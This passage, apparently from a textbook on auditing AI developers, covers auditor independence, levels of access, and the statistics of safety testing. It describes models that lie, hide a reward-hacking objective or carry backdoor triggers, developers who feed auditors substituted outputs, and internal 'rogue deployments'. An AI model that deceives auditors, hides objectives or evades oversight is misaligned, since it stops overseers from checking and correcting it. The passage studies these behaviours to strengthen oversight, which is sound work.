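The last row is calculated from the others. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were actually over the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% as over, so they revealed at most 35% of the violations. The reform raised *d*, the share of bad cases that the auditor fails in the earlier formula, from about 35% to about 86%.

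The false readings clustered just below the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors under the old system placed 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat checks. An auditor inventing a number would choose that range because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Plants knew the audit dates and could have run cleaner on those days, which might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat checks. It can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because plants in both knew the dates.

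Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The reform therefore did not work only by attracting better people. The firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so more often when it was in their financial interest.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, which fits with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also influenced the average, and the effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers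 capped the top 1% of readings. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so their trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also explain that repeat checks would be weak by themselves, because an auditor who needs plants to hire it still profits from a reputation for leniency. This is probably also why the three-year limit had achieved so little, since an auditor who had to leave one plant could use the same reputation to win another.

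### What carries over to AI

In the Illinois audit, as in the old Gujarat system, the auditee picks the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Illinois forbids payment that depends on results, but auditors still want to be rehired. The trial gives good reason to expect that some auditors will slant their reports in the auditee's favor under these conditions, even competent ones who would be honest under another arrangement.

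The full reform would suit hiring tools well because a second auditor can recompute an impact ratio from the raw applications, just as a second chemist can test the same outlet pipe. In a city with 500 employers that need a bias audit, the city's agency could charge each employer a standard fee, assign auditors at random and repeat a fifth of the audits.

Frontier developers are a harder case, partly because a judgement about adequacy may not have a right answer that a second assessment can approximate, as a repeat visit can for a pollution reading. A bonus for agreeing with the second assessor might then teach auditors to give the conventional answer. There would also be fewer audits to check. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but if six developers each had two adequacy assessments a year, checking 20% of them would mean only two or three checks, too few to tell a lenient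 auditor from an unlucky one. Random assignment also works badly when only one or two firms are competent for the job.

The effect on behaviour may not carry over either. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so a truthful bad report could be very expensive for a plant. Under the Illinois law, such a report exposes a developer to a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation.

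Parts of the Gujarat reform could still work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which amounts to a repeat check. For questions with definite answers, such as whether the developer ran a promised test, repeat checks should work about as well as they did in Gujarat. The regulator could also plant faults, like those suggested earlier for licence applicants, in a developer's real records and pay the auditor a bonus for each one found. This would measure accuracy without a second audit, though a developer that knew where the faults were could tip off an auditor it liked.

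### Shared blind spots

An auditor with no motive to please the developer may still miss the faults that the developer missed. Suppose a developer tests its model's biology knowledge with a published set of questions that leaves out an important step in making a weapon. If the auditor uses the same questions, it won't test the model's knowledge of that step either.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, build this problem into a way of grading independence. Their protocol, published in September, is for audits of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and for audits in which an AI agent does some of the checking. It gives an audit a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

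| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components in common | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee's own team or system | Same model, tools and hosting | The system under audit |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools or hosting | The company that runs it |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, maker and tools | Nobody, once the record exists, without leaving a trace |
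| 3 | An auditor that someone else appoints and pays | No AI component in common | Nobody, even while the system creates the record, unless the secure hardware fails |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator-appointed auditor gets 3 for control, but the audit gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the auditee's own model on the auditee's own account of events. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the middle grade is at most 1.

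On this scale, the Illinois auditor gets at most 2 for control. An IVO also gets at most 2 because the developer hires it, even though the government licenses it. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3. That seems too high, because the maker chooses the notified body and usually pays it directly, which fits their description of a 2.

#### The chance that both miss a fault

Let pA be the chance that the auditee misses a fault and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is pA·pB. To allow for shared blind spots, let A equal 1 when the auditee misses the fault and 0 otherwise, and define B the same way for the auditor. The average of A is pA, and its standard deviation is √(pA(1−pA)). The product A·B equals 1 only when both miss the fault, so its average is the chance that both miss it.

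The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or P(both miss) − pA·pB. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

With both miss rates at 20%, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the square root is 16%. If errors are uncorrelated, both miss the same 4% of faults. At ρ = 0.5, both miss the same 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%. At ρ = 1, both miss the same 20%, so the audit catches no additional faults.

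For example, if a system has 1,000 faults and the developer misses 200, an auditor whose errors are uncorrelated with the developer's catches 160 of those 200. If the correlation is ρ = 0.5, the auditor catches only 80. Either auditor catches 80% of all faults, so a test of general ability would show no difference between them. But an audit is mainly useful for finding the faults the developer missed, and the correlation lowers that catch rate from 80% to 40%.

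Hiring more auditors with the same blind spot doesn't help much. If every pair of auditors has correlation ρ, then *n* of them are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, so the correlation for audits could well be different, but the result suggests that using models from different makers only partly solves the problem.

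People also share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a classic software experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Presumably some inputs were hard. A developer's safety team and its auditors may have studied at the same universities and read the same papers, so an official should want at least some of the tests to come from people with a different background.

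#### How much the grades show

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many of the faults an auditee missed would be found under different audit arrangements. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family, with records nobody can secretly change, would find 8.9% of the hardest kinds of fault. An internal team with entirely different AI and even better records would find 51.6%. They conclude that a company should improve its evidence first, then use different AI components, and only then change who controls the auditor.

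These percentages depend on openly stated assumptions. One is that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it catches when the auditee pays it, compared with 100% for an auditor that someone else appoints and pays. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that 90% is optimistic. Under the old system there, auditors from outside firms revealed at most 35% of violations, although some probably never measured the pollution at all. If the true figure for AI auditors is near that low, changing who appoints and pays the auditor should be much higher on the list.

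### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and called on other frontier developers to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access by 15 October and will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

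OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can find more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion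 because its business is evaluating models and it is becoming an embedded evaluator. The argument is still good, and the gains from deeper access are partly measurable.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that people with such ties would often have to withdraw from a financial audit, that METR has too few staff for the task, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

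The last objection seems the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't remove the supervisor over a critical report. An evaluator who is there at the developer's invitation has to consider whether a critical report will end that invitation. Embedding could also strengthen career ties, because people who share an office for a year tend to become friends and sometimes colleagues. It may weaken independence of method too, if evaluators come to rely on the developer's own tools and models to search its records.

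Embedding an evaluator probably improves detection but may make reporting worse. Suppose an ordinary outside auditor finds 40% of the faults and reports 95% of those, revealing 38% of all faults. An embedded evaluator that finds 80% and reports only 60% of those reveals 48%. It reveals fewer than the outside auditor only if its reporting rate falls below 47.5%. On these invented numbers, embedding is still better after a considerable loss of independence, but not after a loss as severe as the one in Gujarat.

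There is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", operating outside the company's control. METR says the process gave it more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. However, the finding was about an industry-wide problem, and METR might find it harder to criticise a single participating company.

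Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that giving embedded evaluators access may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A developer could make its promise more credible by agreeing not to end the arrangement before a fixed term is over, to let the evaluators publish without its approval, and to explain publicly whenever it refuses them access. Anthropic's own principles go part of the way by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

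### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on auditees. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contract terms. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would address career ties that none of the payment models below can address. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might benefit from more auditing.

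The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform is a levy. Every developer above a certain size pays into a fund, and a public body uses it to hire auditors and assign them to developers. Developers still pay for the audits instead of taxpayers, but no developer can reward or punish its own auditor. The body must set the fees high enough to pay for proper work. Duflo and colleagues warn that random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

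*Users of the report* could pay instead. Investors pay some credit rating agencies, while other agencies charge the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared how both kinds of agency rated the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the rated company had more business at stake. Investors in AI developers could fund audits this way, but they mostly want to know about risks to their money, and each would prefer that the others pay.

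An insurer has a better motive to check an audit carefully, because it loses money when it relies on one that wrongly passed a system. This motive works for ordinary harms, such as a discrimination claim over a hiring tool, but less well for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses no more from a $10 trillion pandemic than from a $1 billion accident, so it has no financial reason to check for the pandemic more carefully.

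Donors can support non-profit auditors that take no money from developers. But the auditors then depend on the donors, and some critics object to that too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties could give evaluators an incentive to reach unfavourable conclusions. If so, a pass from such an evaluator is stronger evidence than usual, and a fail is weaker evidence. But some members of the movement work for developers, so it isn't obvious which way the ties would bias an evaluator.

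Funding audits through a levy and having a public body assign the auditors looks like the best of these options for any audit a government means to rely on. The main objection is that an auditor who no longer depends on the developer may depend on officials instead. An administration could assign a lenient auditor to a company it wants to help, or a hostile one to a company it dislikes. Drawing the auditor by lot from an accredited list would remove most of that discretion, provided the list has more than two or three names.

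## What the auditor is allowed to examine

Even an auditor with no financial reason to be lenient can judge only what the developer lets them examine. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer lets one auditor only send the model questions, and that auditor reports that the model refused them all. It lets another auditor also train a copy of the model a little further, and that auditor finds that the copy then gives detailed instructions. Both reports are true, but an official who received only the first might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

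### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system but see only its outputs. One working piece of attack code is enough to prove that a model can write attack code. Outputs are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

Black-box access can go well beyond what customers get. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), it includes versions of the model without refusal training, copies from different points in training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off the safety filters. These help an auditor tell whether a model is unable to answer or is declining to.

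*Model internals* are the numbers inside the system. Training sets the weights, the model calculates activations as it processes an input, and gradients measure how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. White-box access lets the auditor examine all of these and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers only some internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

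*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and deployed a system. This includes training records and company documents, and auditors can also interview staff.

| Access | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The model wrote working attack code in the tests | Whether it has abilities that the tests failed to draw out |
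| Model internals | Further training did not bring back the dangerous ability | Whether the company released this version |
| Training records | The test questions were not in the training data | How the model behaves in use |
| Company documents | The safety officer approved the release in advance | Whether the officer had read the test results |
| Staff | Engineers skip a required review when a deadline is close | How often this happens |

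The auditor's time, data and computing power determine how strongly an audit can support its conclusions. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack once in 200 attempts. An auditor with enough computing power for 20 attempts has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while one with enough for 1,000 has a 99% chance. For short answers, grey-box access can save much of this effort, because the auditor can read the probability of a dangerous answer directly.

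The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week in 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that fail. However, during a longer evaluation the developer may change the model before release, leaving the auditor with results for an outdated version.

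### The dispute over black-box access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works regardless of the system's internals. AI also suits this kind of audit because an auditor can easily query a system repeatedly. Cen and Alur add that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

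That guarantee holds only if the company runs the real system on the auditor's exact query and returns the answer unaltered. A company that wanted to pass could give the auditor a better-behaved version of the system.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, even when the company is honest. The auditor can't study the model separately from its filters, so a safe answer may come from a filter that an attacker could bypass. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And a model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how it made that decision.

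They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Comparing answers to conservative and liberal users can reveal pandering, but can't rule it out for questions the auditor didn't ask. Suppose instead that the auditor examines the model's activations and finds that no classifier can predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. This is stronger evidence that the model won't pander, because it doesn't seem to represent the difference.

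The two papers are mostly compatible, because a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Black-box access may be all an auditor needs to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a model has no dangerous abilities, especially if the developer will let customers fine-tune the model or will publish its weights.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

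Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and accepts less without verification.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of one system, some internal information about it, and a few key staff | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
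| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of the main systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | At least several months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, including their internals, the training data, and any process or relevant person | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
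| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware, and company sites at short notice | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer runs a safety test ten times and reports only the most reassuring result. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept it. An AAL-2 auditor, who repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads some of the logs, has a good chance of noticing the selective reporting, but could easily miss a more dangerous model that the developer had trained in secret.

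AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the auditee pay the auditor, so an Illinois audit paid for by the developer couldn't reach that level, no matter how much the auditor saw.

The proposal counts AAL-1 as black-box access even though it includes logits, the raw scores behind the model's word probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box. They also propose three "access levels", which describe what an evaluator receives, not how much confidence the audit deserves. An audit report can avoid confusion over these labels by listing exactly what the auditor saw.

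#### Why the top levels are not yet feasible

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They describe three obstacles.

The auditor must know that nothing important is missing from the evidence it is shown. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a company can switch off a safeguard in a moment. Auditors could look for secret training by comparing a company's computing capacity with its records of use, but the records would have to be very accurate. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their use over 90 days, the missing 3% is 270,000 chip-days, enough to run 9,000 chips for 30 days.

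The information that would reassure the auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. The third obstacle is that a conclusion can become false soon after the auditor reaches it, so the upper levels need constant monitoring. Embedded evaluators could do part of this work, but few developers have any, and the access they receive is in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo Research's head of research said in December that OpenAI had limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

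### Testing how much access an audit needs

More access is expensive, so it would help to know how much it improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published experiments on this question in November. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that receives what an auditor would see and learns to give the audit's answer. They varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

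| | Fairness gap | Manipulated evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the difference between two groups in what the model predicts on average? | Did the developer secretly substitute the response to another input? | Did the model lie in its answer? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
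| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

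A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a network's input and its output. The researchers revealed the layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

If a model selects 45% of men and 40% of women, its fairness gap is 0.05. To create a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating two groups differently and penalised others for doing so. They scored the probe by its average error on classifiers it had not been trained on.

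Data and computing power mattered more than deeper access. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor tests the hiring tool on 100 applications from each group, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 from each group, chance moves it by only about 0.7 points. Seeing the tool's hidden layers would do little to make the estimate more precise.

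#### Detecting manipulated evidence

In the next task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, the auditor submits an application that the hiring tool would reject, and the developer returns the tool's response to a similar application it would accept. The researchers made this hard to detect by choosing substitute inputs close to the original, for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

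They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. With full access, the probe therefore scored about 0.69 and was still often unable to tell. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data added little, and larger probes rarely helped.

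The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose the closest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection, because these substitutes scored unusually close to the model's dividing line between yes and no. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that catches careless manipulation will also catch careful manipulation.

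#### Detecting lies

For the language models, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe is given the question and the reply but not the instruction. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

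On average, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The table gives average scores.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma could give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

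The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, or switching to a different answer under similar pressure. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the switched answers, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. At every access level that included hidden layers, more training data slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the lies it was trained on.

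An auditor who reported only the 0.99 figure would badly mislead an official about lies in general. The argument for white-box access is also a little weaker, because looking inside a model helps most when the auditor already has good examples of what to look for.

#### When data can replace deeper access

In the table, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, and those with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so 30 times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. On Mistral, more data could fully make up for it. A regulator might therefore accept more transcripts from a developer that refuses to reveal any layers, although the score would then never reach 0.98. For the fairness gap, the auditor should ask for more queries and hardly needs the layers. For the careful manipulation, no number of queries helped an auditor who saw only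 predictions.

Charnock and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and an auditor testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Extra queries can replace deeper access only if the outputs the auditor can realistically collect contain the information the auditor needs.

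#### Limits of the experiments

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks each take five inputs and, going by their layer sizes, have only 865 parameters. The largest fairness probe is more than 200 times the size of the model it audits, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer would be examining a model much larger than the probe. The language models are much more realistic, but the main lie task uses models that were told to lie about simple statements.

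The researchers also knew the right answers and could train the probes on them, which a real auditor often can't do. Some of their charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, but an auditor wouldn't know which run that was. The experiments didn't vary the time available or the access to weights, training records, documents or staff. They are good evidence that the right mix of resources depends on the question, but the exchange rates they found between resources shouldn't be written into law. They don't show that access to one hidden layer is enough to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

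### The search for a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment used human auditors to compare levels of access. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this original auditing game, in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. For instance, if a reward model wrongly favoured long answers, such a model might pad its answers and deny it when asked.

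Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to an API, which could query the model but not look inside it, did not. This is the result expected from Casper and colleagues' argument, and the task is closer to a real search for misbehaviour than estimating a fairness gap is. But the team with API access may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which matters because a developer might be willing to share only one of them.

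The game is hard to repeat with human auditors because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, they can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and they vary in skill. AI auditing agents avoid part of this problem because a researcher can restart them with no memory of earlier games. Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 language models for such tests, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to disclose. Running the same agent on each model with different levels of access would test the effect of access better than one game between a few teams.

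### Companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors can access. The word probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its design to competitors. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. A malicious evaluator given a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

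Privacy law may restrict who sees training data that contains personal information. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent a company from showing certain information to foreign nationals. Staff also have to spend time setting up the auditor's access, answering questions and supervising how the access is used.

The strength of these reasons depends greatly on what the auditor wants to see. A developer can't take back leaked weights, whereas leaked minutes of a safety meeting would mostly embarrass the company. Black-box access also carries risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use an ordinary API to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of a model, so developers already accept some of this risk from paying customers. A general appeal to trade secrets therefore doesn't justify refusing all deeper access.

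Companies also want control over the auditors themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. A Russian-language summary of that report, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, mentions two other measures under consideration: having company staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working for rival labs at the same time.

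Barring auditors from working for rival developers would prevent some leaks, but six developers would then need six auditors, and the field has few. An auditor that did only this work would also get all its income from one developer, which would severely compromise its independence.

### Secure ways to give access

An auditor can use a model's internals without taking a copy of its weights. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors use an interface to run their own tests on the developer's servers and receive the results. Some results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to particular requests and someone else decides. Under another proposal, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data to develop tests, which the developer's servers then run on the real model.

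*On-site review* gives auditors more freedom. They work at the developer's offices, where they can examine the model and sensitive documents without taking either away. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. More than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies planning a merger similarly use "clean teams", who may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest.

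Contracts can bind auditors to confidentiality and penalize leaks, as they already do for employees. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. Dividing sensitive material among several auditors limits what any one of them can leak, but makes it harder for the lead auditor to connect faults in different parts of the company.

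Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. A *secure enclave* is protected hardware that can run the auditor's test on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a claim about private data without revealing the data. For example, a company could prove that a model meets a fairness limit. These proofs still need too much computing power for large models.

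Security measures have to protect the auditor's secrets as well. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the auditee from observing or influencing the tests, since a developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. Company staff who watch the auditor work could learn what the tests are. A reasonable compromise would let staff check what auditors take out of the room but not see which tests they run inside it. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditing standards allow.

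## Unreasonable assumptions in audit reports

Auditors leave some premises unproved, however much access they have. An auditor who calculates the hiring tool's impact ratio can reasonably assume that the spreadsheet divides correctly. An assumption is *unreasonable* if the auditor has not proved it, the conclusion depends on it, and the available evidence makes it doubtful.

Whether an assumption is reasonable depends on the evidence at the time of the audit, so an unreasonable assumption can turn out to be true. Suppose the vendor announces an update in November, and in January the auditor passes the tool based on data from October without asking what changed. The auditor's assumption that nothing important had changed was unreasonable, even if the update only altered the colour of the buttons.

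### The premise test

To find unreasonable assumptions in an audit report, a reader can write down the report's conclusion, list every premise it needs, and suppose each premise false in turn. If the conclusion still holds, the premise doesn't matter. Otherwise, the reader looks for evidence for and against the premise.

Suppose the auditor finds a ratio of 0.89 on last year's applications and concludes that the tool will meet the 0.8 limit for men and women this year.

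| Premise | If it is false | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet divides correctly | The conclusion fails | Millions of people use the software | Reasonable |
| The vendor has not changed the scoring model | The conclusion fails | The vendor announced an update | Unreasonable |
| This year's applicants resemble last year's | The conclusion may fail | The employer now recruits for a different job | Unreasonable |
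| The training data included as many women as men | The conclusion survives, because the auditor measured the outcomes | None needed | Irrelevant |

Supposing premises false one at a time can miss a problem when the auditor has two reasons for the same conclusion. For example, a developer might argue that its model won't help with a cyberattack because the model lacks the skill and because a filter blocks such requests. The conclusion holds if one reason fails but not if both do, and a single change could make both fail. A more capable model might have the skill and also phrase its answers in ways the filter misses. The reader should therefore also suppose premises false together when the same cause could make them fail.

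### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If each request has an independent chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a model shows no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate may be zero, but the test doesn't rule out 1%, which would mean about 10,000 harmful answers per million dangerous requests. At any rate above 1%, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

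Even the 1% depends on two premises: that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use.

| What the auditor tested | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated requests | 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 30 requests in ten wordings each, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| 30 requests in ten wordings each, correlation 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
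| 300 unrelated requests, none of a kind that makes up 5% of real use | 300 | 5.9% | 59,000 |

A model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others. The formula used to calculate that ten auditors were equivalent to 1.8 independent ones also applies to wordings, so at a correlation of 0.5 the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials.

In the last row, the auditor tested only in English, while 5% of real requests come in other languages. The auditor has no evidence of how often the model fails on those requests, so the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. Suppose the model never fails in English and fails 20% of the time in other languages. It would then fail 10,000 times in a million requests, and another million tests in English would not reveal any of those failures.

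People who want a harmful answer also keep trying. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing the auditor's test, but someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

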